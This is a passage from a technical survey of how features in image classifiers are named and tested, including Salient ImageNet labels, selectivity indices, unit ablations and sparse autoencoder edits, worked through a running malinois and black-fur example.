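where the average covers the training photographs that the network assigns to class c. This is the feature's average contribution to the class's logit. The five features with the highest values went to human judges. The ranking ignores what a feature contributes to other classes, so a high rank for the malinois doesn't show that the feature separates it from the German shepherd.

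The judges were workers on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each task concerned one class and one feature. For the feature, workers saw the five photographs that activated it most among those the network had assigned to the class. With each photograph, they also saw a heat map and a copy that Singla and Feizi had altered to increase the activation. The altered copy, called a feature attack, can help when a heat map is ambiguous. In one example, the heat map covers both a cougar and some wires, and the feature attack suggests that the feature responds to the wires. For the class, workers saw its names, a definition, links to Wikipedia and three ordinary photographs.

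Workers then decided whether the highlighted property was part of the main object, part of a separate object or part of the background. They rated their confidence from 1 to 5 and explained their choice in a sentence. Five workers judged each pair of class and feature. The feature counted as core for that class if most of them chose the main object, and as spurious if most chose a separate object or the background.

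Singla and Feizi covered 232 classes. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022) added the other 768, bringing the total to 5,000 class-feature pairs, of which 4,370 are core and 630 are spurious. The spurious pairs span 357 classes, and for 15 classes all five features are spurious. The second study paid workers ten cents per task, or about eight dollars an hour on average, which implies that a typical task took about 45 seconds.

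Singla and colleagues also checked whether the top five photographs were representative. For each pair, they took the 260 training photographs in the class that activated the feature most, about a fifth of the class, and showed workers the heat maps for 15 of them. For 95.26 percent of the 5,000 pairs, most workers judged that the heat maps all highlighted the same property. The rate was 96.48 percent for core pairs and 86.83 percent for spurious ones.

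This is good evidence that the features are consistent within a class, at least among the photographs that activate them strongly. But every comparison was made within one class, so a feature that passes the check for both the briard and the malinois could still respond to one property in briards and another in malinois.

"Core" and "spurious" describe how a feature relates to a class. Singla and colleagues show a feature, probably for mountains, that is core for three landscape classes, including valleys and volcanoes, and spurious for the Alpine ibex, the marmot and skis. In *Spuriosity Rankings* (Moayeri, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a flower feature is core for the daisy and spurious for the monarch butterfly. In both cases the feature may well have a stable meaning, and only its relation to the class changes.

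The totals also give a rough idea of how often classes share features. The lists have 5,000 places and only 2,048 features to fill them, so the features listed appear for at least 2.4 classes each on average. Many features could still appear only once, because a few very common ones could account for the rest. A feature that appears only once is not necessarily class-specific in effect, since it could be the sixth most important feature for a dozen other breeds.

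### Feature 1770

Feature 1770 is core for both the malinois and the briard, the only two classes that have it among their top five. It ranks third for the briard. All five workers who judged it on briards chose the main object, but their explanations in Salient ImageNet differ. Two wrote that the focus was on the dog's hair, two that it was on the eyes, and one that it was on the briard, and none of them mentioned colour. The workers who named the eyes rated their confidence 5, and those who named the hair rated theirs 4.

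A briard's long hair usually falls over its eyes, so a heat map that is hottest there fits both "long hair" and "eyes". A malinois has a short-haired face with uncovered eyes, so if feature 1770 responds to the same property in both breeds, "long hair" is probably the wrong name. "Eyes" would fit better, and so would "dark fur around the eyes", since many briards are black and a malinois's mask should extend to its eyelids. The black-fur hypothesis is therefore worth testing on this feature, but the votes are not stronger evidence for it than for the eyes.

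The feature also does not look specific to the malinois. It ranks third by contribution to the briard's logit, although the two breeds have little in common at first sight. The briard shares at least one more of its five features with another breed, since Salient ImageNet lists feature 1059 for both the briard and the toy poodle.

Answers about other shared dog features vary similarly. In Salient ImageNet, all five workers who judged feature 1911 on the Blenheim spaniel named the ears, but none of the five did on the redbone, a hound. One named the neck and head, and another, with a confidence of 1, complained that the altered images did not show the focus well. Redbones also have long hanging ears, so the feature may detect ears in both breeds even though the workers described it differently.

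Feature 1065 is harder to name. On chihuahuas, two workers named an ear and one the face, while another noticed that the highlighted area followed the edges of the dog and spread into the background. Salient ImageNet still marks the feature as core because nobody chose the background. On Shetland sheepdogs, the answers in Salient ImageNet include the legs, skin, head and neck. No single body part covers all of these. The feature could respond to an outline or a texture found in several places, or it could have no simple name.

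The answers agree better for feature 287. Most workers placed it on the face for both the Eskimo dog and the Siberian husky in Salient ImageNet. These breeds look much alike, so a common property is more plausible for them than for the malinois and the briard. But the answer "face" does not show whether the feature depends on the pale eyes, the dark markings or the shape of the muzzle.

### What a core vote means

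The disagreement over hair and eyes did not affect feature 1770's label, because workers had to judge where the focus lay, not agree on a property, and both hair and eyes are parts of a dog. A worker who wrote "Focus on the bear" about a toy poodle feature in Salient ImageNet still voted for core. Another worker chose the main object for an American Staffordshire terrier feature in the same dataset, but remarked that the highlighted portion was inconsistent between the images.

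This design was reasonable for Singla and Feizi's purpose, which was to find features that lie outside the object, such as fingers in photographs of Band-Aids. Knowing a feature's location is enough for that purpose, but it cannot justify the name "black fur", because the colour, texture and shape of a malinois's muzzle all occupy the same place. The unanimous vote on feature 1770 is strong evidence that the feature responds to the briard and not to the grass behind it. However, the vote provides only five short, conflicting explanations of which property of the briard matters.

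A core label is also weak evidence that a particular classifier uses the feature. The robust network does use the five features, since their average contributions are large, but other classifiers may rely on different parts of the image. Singla and Feizi tested a standard ResNet-50 on photographs of drakes, adding mild noise where each of the five drake features was active. Noise on the regions of the three core features, which include the bird's head, reduced accuracy from 95.4 percent by at most 4.6 percentage points. Noise on the regions of the two spurious features, which include the water, reduced it by at least 41.5 points. Singla and Feizi found similar trends across classes after equalising the average size of the disturbance, which makes it less likely that the difference arose only because noise disrupts smooth water more than a patterned head.

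The drake is an extreme example, chosen to show the problem, but it suggests that a core feature found for the malinois in one network may not be the property another network uses to recognise the breed.

### Combinations of neurons

Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2023), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, argue that single neurons are the wrong units to label. They start from the contributions ψ(j) = weight(c, j) × activation(j) that the penultimate features make to one class's logit. They compute this list of contributions for every training photograph of the class and apply principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the lists vary most. Each direction v is a combination of neurons, has length one and is at right angles to all the others. The contribution of one such component to the logit is

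α = [Σⱼ v(j)] × [Σⱼ v(j) × (ψ(j) − ψ̄(j))]

where ψ̄(j) is the average of ψ(j) over the class. The second bracket measures how far a photograph lies from the class average along v, and the first converts this distance into logit units.

With two neurons, v could be (0.6, 0.8). If a photograph's contributions exceed the class averages by 1.2 and 1.6, the second bracket equals 0.6 × 1.2 + 0.8 × 1.6 = 2.0. The first bracket equals 1.4, so α is 2.8, which is the amount by which the logit exceeds its class average. In general, the α values of all the components and a constant add up to the logit, so switching from neurons to components preserves the logit.

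Salient ImageNet ranks neurons by their average contribution to a class, while the components capture variation around that average, so the two methods should pick out different features of the malinois. A black mask that nearly every malinois has could contribute a lot on average but vary little between photographs. A police harness that appears in a tenth of the photographs would contribute little on average but could dominate a component. The components are therefore well suited to finding subgroups within a class, which is what Neuhaus and colleagues wanted, and perhaps less suited to finding what all members of a breed share.

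Their criticism of the neurons is still partly justified. In the robust network behind Salient ImageNet, the five top neurons for a class often share the same top photographs. Three of the five badger neurons have exactly the same five top photographs. For the class "groom", four neurons look nearly identical, but Neuhaus and colleagues report that workers voted three of them spurious and one core. Three of these four votes were split three to two. A list of five features for the malinois could also contain several versions of one property, and we would learn little from a close vote on any of them.

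Neuhaus and colleagues also point out that a network with 2,048 neurons and 1,000 classes has to reuse neurons, so some are labelled with several classes whose images look quite different. The malinois and the briard may therefore share feature 1770 without sharing a property that people would recognise.

### Whether a named feature triggers the class

Neuhaus and colleagues also object that Salient ImageNet does not show whether a feature labelled spurious is harmful, meaning that the feature alone, without the object, makes the classifier predict the class. They tested this for a selection of the 322 components of their own that two people had agreed were spurious, searching the nine million photographs in OpenImages for ones that strongly activated the component but did not show the object. They found photographs of bird feeders without a hummingbird that four classifiers all labelled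 "hummingbird", and photographs of graffiti without a train that all four labelled "freight car".

These photographs show that such errors happen and that classifiers trained in different ways share them. They don't show how often the errors happen, because Neuhaus and colleagues kept only photographs that the classifiers got wrong. The researchers also ran a smaller test that avoids this selection, using photographs collected without consulting any model. It included ten each of bird feeders without hummingbirds, canal-side buildings without gondolas and American flags without flagpoles. Their robust network predicted the absent object in six, eight and seven of these photographs, respectively. When they removed the positive part of the spurious component's α from the class's logit, the counts fell to three, four and zero. The samples are small, but this intervention gives much stronger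 evidence than a heat map could that the named components contribute to the errors.

The Salient ImageNet group has a different kind of evidence that its labels matter for real photographs, although it does not answer this objection directly. Moayeri and colleagues ranked each class's validation photographs by how strongly they activated the class's spurious features, then compared accuracy on the ten highest and ten lowest photographs in each of the 357 classes with such features. All 89 classifiers they tested did worse overall when the spurious features were weak. For example, otters were harder to classify on land than in water. The photographs were unedited, but otters on land may also differ from otters in water in other ways, such as pose. The comparison also concerns features that help when the object is present, whereas Neuhaus and colleagues ask what happens when the object is absent.

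For black fur, the standard of Neuhaus and colleagues is probably too demanding. One could collect photographs of black rugs, Newfoundlands and groenendaels and count how many the classifier labels "malinois". A high count would show that black fur is enough to trigger the class. But the classifier might use black fur even if the count were zero, because a feature can raise a class's logit without making it the highest. On a groenendael, the groenendael logit would normally be higher. Testing whether a feature suffices for a prediction can confirm that the classifier uses the feature, but a failed test does not show that the classifier ignores it.

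### Names proposed by software

Judging neurons by hand is slow, and most neurons in a network are never judged this way. Early software for naming neurons, such as Network Dissection (2017), compared a neuron's heat maps with photographs in which people had outlined each concept. It could therefore find only concepts that people had already outlined, which rarely included black muzzles.

CLIP-Dissect, which Tuomas Oikarinen and Tsui-Wei Weng published in 2022, removed the need for outlines. It relies on CLIP and requires only a set of photographs and a list of candidate names. CLIP scores how well every name fits every photograph, so each name has a list of scores with one entry per photograph. The neuron has a list of activations on the same photographs. The software then picks

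name = argmax over m of similarity(q, P(m))

where q is the list of activations and P(m) is the list of CLIP scores for name m. If the neuron is active on the photographs for which CLIP gives "black fur" a high score, and inactive on the rest, it receives that name.

The list of names limits what CLIP-Dissect can find. If the list contains "malinois" and "dog" but not "black muzzle", CLIP-Dissect will probably label a neuron for black muzzles "malinois" or "dog". CLIP's training data may also include so many captioned pictures of malinois that CLIP gives "malinois" a high score for any fawn dog with a dark face. The match is a correlation over the chosen photographs, so it has the same weakness as a row of nine top photographs.

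More recent methods also test the proposed name. LINE (2026) uses image editing to remove the named object from photographs. If the name is right, removing the object and leaving the rest of the photograph unchanged should lower the neuron's activation. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) checks whether the named concept activates the neuron. The two checks are complementary. A picture of a groenendael could show that black fur activates a feature in a dog other than a malinois, and a malinois with its black fur edited to fawn could show that the activation depends on the black. Both checks concern the feature's content, not its effect on class scores.

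### Scoring a name

To score a name, one needs to know whether each photograph shows the named property and whether the feature fires on it, meaning that its activation exceeds some threshold. For the name "black fur", recall is the share of photographs showing black fur on which the feature fires, and precision is the share of photographs on which the feature fires that show black fur. A feature that fires on every dog has perfect recall but poor precision, while one that fires only on Newfoundlands has perfect precision but poor recall. Raising the threshold usually improves precision and either lowers recall or leaves it unchanged.

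Both scores depend on the test photographs. The table covers one feature on two invented test sets. Any visible black fur, including a mask, counts as black fur.

| Photographs | First set | Feature fires | Second set | Feature fires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malinois, black fur visible | 95 | 90 | 100 | 95 |
| Malinois, no black fur visible | 5 | 1 | 100 | 20 |
| Other dog, black fur visible | 5 | 4 | 100 | 80 |
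| Other dog, no black fur visible | 895 | 5 | 100 | 1 |

On the first set, the feature fires on 100 photographs, of which 94 show black fur and 91 show a malinois. The set contains 100 photographs with black fur and 100 with a malinois, so "black fur" has a precision and recall of 94 percent, and "malinois" has 91 percent for both. Either name would look excellent if scored alone. Only the ten photographs that show a malinois without black fur, or black fur without a malinois, can distinguish the two names.

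The second set has equal numbers of all four kinds, and the feature fires at about the same rate on each kind as before. It now fires on 196 photographs. "Black fur" has a precision of 89 percent and a recall of 88 percent, while "malinois" falls to 59 and 58 percent. The feature has not changed, but this test set shows clearly that black fur is the better name. (The feature still fires more readily on black fur if the dog is a malinois, so the name is not perfect.)

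Salient ImageNet's panels are an extreme version of the first set. The five photographs for feature 1770 on the briard's page all come from the briard class, so "hair", "eyes" and "briard" fit them about equally well, and even more careful workers could not have determined from those pictures which label was right. ImageNet as a whole is far better balanced, because it includes many black dogs that are not malinois. Malinois without visible black fur are harder to find, but photographs of old dogs with grey muzzles or of only a fawn flank would help, and one can also recolour a dog's black mask with an image editor.

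Ge Yan, Tuomas Oikarinen and Tsui-Wei Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, ask when such a score is trustworthy. They treat naming as machine learning in reverse, because it starts with a fixed function, the neuron, and searches for a concept that matches it, instead of starting with a concept and searching for a function that detects it. Guarantees from learning theory about how well a result carries over to new data therefore also apply to names.

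Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, gives an idea of the sizes involved. Suppose a name's score is the share of photographs on which the name and the neuron agree, and we compare 1,000 candidate names on n randomly drawn photographs. With a probability of at least 95 percent, every score is then within

√( ln(40,000) / 2n )

of the value it would have on an unlimited supply of such photographs. This is about 10 percentage points for 500 photographs and 2.3 points for 10,000. Longer lists of names need more photographs, though not many more, because the number of names only enters through a logarithm. On the first test set, "black fur" agrees with the feature on 98.8 percent of the photographs and "malinois" on 98.2 percent. The difference is far smaller than the 7 points that the formula allows for 1,000 photographs. The formula is cautious, so the true uncertainty is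 smaller.

Yan and colleagues also address stability, or whether another sample of photographs would lead to the same name. They use the bootstrap, which draws new samples from the original photographs with replacement, and repeat the naming on each sample. Their procedure can then report a set of plausible names instead of one. On the first test set, "black fur" has higher precision than "malinois" because the feature fires on four photographs of other black-furred dogs and only one of a malinois without black fur. In about one resample in eight, "malinois" would match or exceed the precision of "black fur", so the label should include both names.

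All these guarantees assume that new photographs come from the same source as the old ones. If nearly all the black-furred dogs in that source are malinois, both names would still score high after a million more photographs. The extra photographs would show which name scores slightly better on that source, but that name could mislead anyone who applied it to a source with many groenendaels.

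## Measuring class selectivity and removing single units

The pictures and names described so far come from a small part of a feature's responses. Researchers compute a class selectivity index to measure how strongly a unit favours one class across a whole test set. They have also removed units one at a time to find out whether selective units matter more to the classifier, and disagreed about the answer for several years.

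### The class selectivity index

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, adapted the index from neuroscience. They average a unit's activation over the test images of each class and pick out the class with the highest average, μ_max. They then compare it with μ_rest, the average over all the other classes:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

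Activations in these networks are never negative, so the index ranges from 0, for a unit with the same average activation on every class, to 1, for a unit that is active on only one class.

Suppose a unit has an average activation of 2.0 on malinois and 0.2 on everything else. Its index is 1.8 / 2.2, or 0.82. The unit is far more active on malinois than on a typical other class, which is evidence that its response is class-specific. The index can't show which concept is responsible, because the formula contains only activations and class labels. Separate units for black masks, whole malinois heads and police harnesses could all have these same averages.

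A high index is also limited evidence that a unit is specific to one class. Suppose a second unit averages 2.0 on malinois, 1.9 on each of ten other breeds and zero on the remaining 989 classes. Then μ_rest is only 0.019 and the index is 0.98. This unit barely distinguishes the malinois from the ten other breeds, yet it scores higher than the first unit because most of the classes in μ_rest are unrelated ones, such as teapots and lorries. Checking whether a unit separates similar breeds requires comparing its averages for those breeds.

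Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, found a similar problem in AlexNet, an early convolutional network trained on ImageNet. One unit had an index of 0.92 for the Monarch butterfly, and 59 of the 60 photographs that activated it most showed Monarchs. But those 59 were only 5 percent of the 1,241 Monarch photographs in the test, and 72 others did not activate the unit at all. At the threshold that best separated Monarchs from the rest, more than 99 percent of the photographs above it showed something else, so nobody could use this unit alone to find Monarchs. The figure is that high partly because fewer than two in a thousand of the photographs showed Monarchs. If a unit were active on every Monarch and on a tenth of the other photographs, 98 percent of the photographs that activated it would still show something else.

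Gale and colleagues also asked people to name the object in images optimised to activate each unit. In one convolutional layer, at least 80 percent of participants saw an object for only about 4 percent of the units, and the object never matched the class for which the unit had its highest index. Participants called one unit "dogs", and the photograph that activated it most showed a flat-coated retriever, but its highest index was for "monitor". Gale and colleagues don't explain this, though flat-coated retrievers and switched-off monitors are both often black. A unit that does detect black fur could likewise have its highest index for the groenendael, or for something that isn't a dog.

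### Selective units and overall accuracy

Morcos and colleagues tested whether a network depends more on units with a high index. They used a small network for handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They set one unit at a time to zero for every image and measured how much performance on test images dropped.

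For the digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity index and the damage from removing it was 0.095, close to zero. For CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so removing selective units tended to do less damage than removing unselective ones. Early layers accounted for most of this negative correlation, and later layers showed no relationship. On ImageNet, too, selective units were no more important than others. *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion* (Morcos and Barrett, 2018) explains to a general audience that "cat neurons", which are active only on cats, matter no more than neurons whose responses make no obvious sense.

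Morcos and colleagues measured only selectivity for classes, and they say it is unclear whether their conclusion extends to selectivity for visual properties. A unit that responds to black fur in twenty breeds is selective for a property rather than a class, so this experiment provides little evidence about the unit's importance.

Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, found that comparing units from different layers can be misleading. In their networks, which had no convolutions, later layers generally contained more selective units but also more redundant ones, whose removal does little harm. Pooling the layers can therefore make selectivity look useless even if the selective units within each layer matter more, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox. When they removed increasingly large groups of units from a single layer,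 removing the most selective ones usually did more damage than removing units at random.

This probably explains only part of the disagreement. The pattern was weak in networks trained with batch normalisation, a standard technique that ResNet-50 also uses. Morcos and colleagues had also compared units within layers and found no benefit from selectivity, though they removed units one at a time.

### Damage to particular classes

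Overall accuracy is a poor measure of what a unit does for one class among hundreds. If removing a unit made an ImageNet classifier miss every malinois and changed nothing else, its overall accuracy would fall by at most 0.1 percentage points. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018) therefore measured the drop in accuracy for each class separately, mainly in an AlexNet trained on Places, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of scene.

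One unit in the network responds to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6 to 50.4 percent, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and by 15 for bedrooms. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy for waterfalls by 50 points and also lowered it for fountains and hot springs. For more than half of the units in the same layer, removing just that unit lowered accuracy for at least one class by more than 10 points.

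The largest of 365 losses will be large partly by chance, since each class has only 200 test photographs. But when Zhou and colleagues removed random directions from the layer, the largest class losses were smaller than when they removed single units, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

Removing one of these units rarely affected only one class. In an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, removing a unit that responds to trade signs on a white background lowered accuracy on the ambulance, tow truck and pop bottle classes. These classes have little in common except that their photographs often contain lettering on something pale. Removing a black-fur unit could similarly lower accuracy on the malinois, groenendael and Newfoundland classes.

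Zhou and colleagues agreed that selectivity is a poor predictor of damage to overall accuracy, but they found that removing more selective units tends to cause a larger drop in accuracy on the worst-affected class. Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018), in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, put this correlation at about −0.22, which is negative because a loss counts as a negative change in accuracy. Some highly selective units were critical for a class, but many were unimportant. Two of these three researchers had worked on the original study and so had a stake in calling the correlation weak, but it accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation. A high index for the malinois is therefore a reason to test a unit, but a weak predictor of how much damage removing it will do.

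### Why removing one unit is a weak test

When several units have the same effect, removing them one at a time can make each seem unimportant. Suppose a classifier scores malinois 3.0 higher than German shepherd on a photograph of a malinois, and two units for black masks each add 2.0 to that margin. Removing either unit leaves a margin of 1.0, so the prediction stays the same. Removing both leaves a margin of −1.0, and the prediction changes to German shepherd.

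Real networks contain a lot of this redundancy. In one layer of a CIFAR-10 network, Amjad and colleagues had to remove about 250 of the most informative units before the network stopped being able to classify, although 100 of those units were enough for full accuracy. In the Places network, removing the ten units that mattered most to a class lowered its accuracy by more than 40 points on average, while removing random units made almost no difference. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, report something similar for whole blocks of a recent family of image classifiers. Removing all blocks of one type lowered accuracy by 3.7 to 8.4 times the sum of the drops from removing each block separately.

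A unit with a low index can also be important. Amjad and colleagues give the example of two units that are each either on or off. If the image belongs to class A when exactly one is on, and to class B otherwise, each unit can be active equally often on both classes. Both units would then have an index of zero, yet the network would need both to tell the classes apart.

Average accuracy can also hide a loss in one class when another class gains. The invented unit from the first section raised the malinois's margin over the German shepherd by 0.3. If photographs of German shepherds activate it just as strongly, removing it would correct some that the classifier had narrowly mistaken for malinois. Accuracy would fall for the malinois and rise for the German shepherd, and the average might not change. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) reports such gains in a model that classifies sounds, where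 removing 26 neurons shared by classical music and jazz improved the recognition of country and pop.

Removing a unit does not always reduce accuracy most for the class the unit is most selective for. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple program to predict the most damaged class from a unit's selectivity for all 365 classes. It was right for 38 percent of units, which is far better than guessing. One reason it often fails is that the loss of accuracy depends on how close the classifier's decisions were before the removal. Removing a unit that is most active on malinois could do more damage to kelpies if the classifier recognises most malinois by a wide margin and most kelpies by a narrow one.

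Removing a component can also do damage by disturbing the network, regardless of what the component encodes. Kousar and Zia compared removing each block with making an equally large change whose channels they had shuffled, so that it no longer matched what the block had computed. In the smallest MambaVision network, removing a block lowered accuracy by 0.34 points on average, and the shuffled changes lowered it by almost exactly as much. In DeiT-Small, an older vision transformer, the two kinds of change had clearly different effects in seven of twelve layers. A drop in accuracy on the malinois after removing a supposed black-fur unit would be more convincing if equally large changes to other units caused a smaller drop.

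According to *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026), later components in a language model can partly compensate for a removed one, which makes the removed component look less important than it was. That can't happen in the penultimate layer of an image classifier, because only a weighted sum follows it. But removing a polysemantic unit from any layer removes all its meanings at once, which is one reason researchers now often suppress SAE features instead.

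### Training networks with more or less selectivity

Removing units from a finished network can't show whether the network needed to learn selective units in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, approached this question by changing the training objective:

minimise classification loss − α × average selectivity

A negative α penalises selectivity and a positive α rewards it. The average covers the units in all layers except the output.

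For a ResNet-18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, a moderate penalty on selectivity lowered the average index from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised accuracy from 51.57 to 53.60 percent. A stronger penalty lowered the index to 0.12 and kept accuracy about the same as with ordinary training. Rewarding selectivity reduced accuracy even at the smallest reward tested, and the largest reward reduced it to about 25 percent. In a small network for CIFAR-10, Leavitt and Morcos cut selectivity by a factor of about 20 and lost only 2 percent in accuracy.

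Penalizing the selectivity of single units could shift that selectivity to directions instead of reducing it. Leavitt and Morcos checked for this by searching each layer for the linear combination of units with the highest selectivity. The penalty generally lowered that maximum too, except in the last two convolutional layers, where the maximum hardly changed. Class-selective directions can therefore remain near the output even when training discourages class-selective units, which is a good reason to search for a malinois feature among directions as well as single units.

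These experiments show that a network can recognise classes without many class-selective units, but an ordinary network may still use the ones it has. In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) studied when such units appear and when they matter, using ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet. Selectivity rose sharply throughout the network during the first epoch (one pass through the training photographs). Within a few epochs it fell in the early and middle layers, but it stayed high in the last group of layers.

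Penalising selectivity in the early and middle layers from the start of training reduced the final accuracy. If the penalty began after one epoch or later, the network was almost as accurate as without it. Ranadive and colleagues suggest that early in training the network behaves almost like a single linear layer, so all its layers learn crude class detectors together. They suggest that the selective units in the earlier layers of a trained network are left over from this phase.

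They also removed units in order of selectivity. In the early and middle layers of a trained network, this did less damage than removing units at random, consistent with the 2018 result. In the last group of layers, it did more damage at every stage of training. The penultimate layer, where one would most naturally look for a malinois feature, averages the output of this last group, so the finding that selective units are unimportant does not carry over to it. However, the experiment removed many units together and measured overall accuracy, so it doesn't show that any single unit matters to its preferred class.

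### Selective units in recent models

Most of the dispute concerned networks that are small and old by today's standards. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) studied vision models with up to 5 billion parameters. They looked for "Rosetta neurons", whose activations closely match those of a neuron in another, independently trained model. Their number grew roughly as the total number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. With a power of 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons has about four times as many Rosetta neurons, so their share falls by more than half.

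Dravid and colleagues then showed OpenAI's GPT-5.4 the 20 images that most activated each neuron and asked whether they shared a single coherent visual feature. In larger models, more of the Rosetta neurons passed this test and fewer of the others did. A larger model may therefore contain more neurons with one clear meaning, such as black fur, even though a randomly chosen neuron is less likely to have one. The test checked only whether the images shared a feature, so a neuron for black fur in every breed would pass as easily as one for the malinois.

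Other recent work also suggests that particular neurons matter to particular classes, usually in groups. *Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers* (2025) reports that some neurons in each layer of a vision transformer contribute more to certain classes, and that these neurons tend to be similar for related classes. *Finding Culture-Sensitive Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that, in models that answer questions about images, removing neurons associated with one culture mainly harmed answers about that culture, while removing random neurons changed little.

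*Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026) removes individual weights instead of units and then retrains the network. Retraining tests something different from removal alone, because a network that can relearn to recognise malinois without a component may still have used that component before.

### Removing a supposed black-fur unit

Suppose a penultimate-layer unit in a ResNet-50 has a high selectivity index for the malinois, and someone sets its output to zero. The change in each logit follows directly from the weights, so the experiment adds a count of the predictions that depend on the unit. ImageNet's validation set has 50 photographs per class, so one changed prediction moves the malinois's accuracy by 2 percentage points. The average change in the malinois's margin over each other class is a better measure, because it includes changes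 too small to alter a prediction.

If removing the unit reduces this margin clearly more than removing other units with similar activations, the classifier probably uses the unit to recognise malinois. The unit could still encode a whole head or a harness. If the margin falls mainly for malinois with a clear black mask, and hardly at all for those with grey muzzles or faces turned away, that would suggest the unit encodes black fur.

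Accuracy losses in the other classes show whether the unit is class-specific in effect. If the groenendael, the schipperke and the Newfoundland lose as much accuracy as the malinois, the unit probably serves black fur in general. Losses for the pug and the bullmastiff would suggest that it responds to a dark mask on a pale coat. The German shepherd and the kelpie are worth checking because they are easy to confuse with the malinois, and their accuracy could rise. The briard is also worth checking because it shares feature 1770 with the malinois in Salient ImageNet. Losses in ImageNet's classes for military uniforms and the muzzles that dogs wear would suggest that the unit responds to working dogs' equipment. Sorting all thousand classes by lost accuracy is best, since a list of likely candidates would miss an unrelated second meaning, like the cauliflower in the digital-clock channel.

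## Suppressing and strengthening sparse autoencoder features

Suppressing an SAE feature is a finer intervention than removing a neuron with several meanings. A researcher changes one feature, leaves the others unchanged, and runs the rest of the classifier on the result.

### How to edit one feature

To train an SAE, one runs many photographs through the finished classifier, stores one layer's activations and minimises the reconstruction error plus the sparsity penalty. The classifier itself doesn't change. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, use this form:

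f = ReLU(W_enc (x − b) + a)

x̂ = W_dec f + b

Here x is the activation vector, f is the list of feature values and x̂ is the reconstruction of x. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and training sets the matrices W_enc and W_dec and the constants a and b. Each column of W_dec is one feature's decoder direction, the pattern of neuron activity that the feature adds to the reconstruction.

To edit a feature, Stevens and colleagues first record the reconstruction error, x − x̂. They change the feature's value, decode the updated list of feature values, add the error back and pass the result to the rest of the network. Without the error, the experiment would mix the effect of the edit with that of an imperfect reconstruction, which can be large. When Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Interpretability*, replaced the final image vector of a CLIP model with its SAE reconstruction,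 without editing any features, accuracy on Tiny ImageNet fell from 56.6 to 36.3 percent.

Once the error is back, everything except the edit cancels. If a feature with decoder direction d goes from value v to value v′, the activations become

x′ = x + (v′ − v) d

Changing a feature's activation from v to v′ in the penultimate layer changes the logit of class c by (v′ − v) × Σⱼ weight(c, j) × d(j), where d is the feature's decoder direction and weight(c, j) is the classifier's weight from unit j to class c. Which class scores change therefore depends on the decoder direction and the classifier's weights, whereas the encoder determines which photographs activate the feature.

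### Editing a classifier with ten classes

In *SALVE* (December 2025), Vegard Flovik reports edits with large effects. He fine-tuned two networks, ResNet-18 (a smaller relative of ResNet-50) and ViT-B/16 (a vision transformer), on Imagenette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes. He then trained SAEs on the last activations before the class scores, which are 512 numbers in the ResNet and 768 in the transformer. His encoder has no ReLU, so feature values can be negative.

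To find the features that matter for a class, Flovik averaged each feature over the photographs of that class and ranked the features by the size of the average. A feature that is rarely active, or that is positive on some photographs and negative on others, has an average near zero. In the ResNet, a single feature dominated each class.

Flovik then edited the classifier's final weights permanently:

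new weight(c, j) = weight(c, j) × max(0, 1 ± α|d(j)|)

The number d(j) is neuron j's entry in the feature's decoder direction, and α sets the strength of the edit. The minus sign suppresses the feature and the plus sign strengthens it. Suppressing the dominant church feature brought the accuracy for churches close to zero and barely affected the other nine classes. On a photograph that contained both a church and a golf ball, suppressing the church feature changed the prediction from church to golf ball, and so did strengthening the golf ball feature. Suppression worked similarly for the other classes and for the transformer.

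*SALVE* also defines a critical suppression threshold, the smallest α at which a class's logit, leaving out the bias, reaches zero on a given photograph. For weak edits it is approximately

α_crit ≈ Σⱼ weight(c, j) × activation(j) / Σⱼ |d(j)| × weight(c, j) × activation(j)

In an invented example, a feature has the direction (0.6, 0.8) on two neurons with activations 2 and 1, and the class has a weight of 1 on both. The logit is 3 and the denominator is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2, so the estimate is 3 / 2 = 1.5. The exact threshold is 1.67, because the second neuron's weight reaches zero at α = 1.25 and can't go lower. The approximation was reasonable for the ResNet but gave far too low a threshold for the transformer.

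Flovik interprets a low threshold as heavy reliance on the feature. However, the threshold concerns a single logit, and a prediction changes as soon as another class's logit is higher. In the transformer, predictions typically changed well before the logit reached zero. For two classes as similar as the malinois and the German shepherd, the α at which the margin between their logits reaches zero would be more informative.

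### A concept or the whole class

The church result is weaker evidence for a concept than it looks, because the dominant church feature may simply represent the class "church". Imagenette contains only one dog breed, the English springer, so features for fur, dogs and springers would all be active on the same photographs. Ranking by class average also favours features for whatever appears in nearly every photograph of a class, including the class itself. *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) trained several kinds of SAE on the same ten classes. With one kind, single features identified four of the classes without error, including the English springer and the petrol pump.

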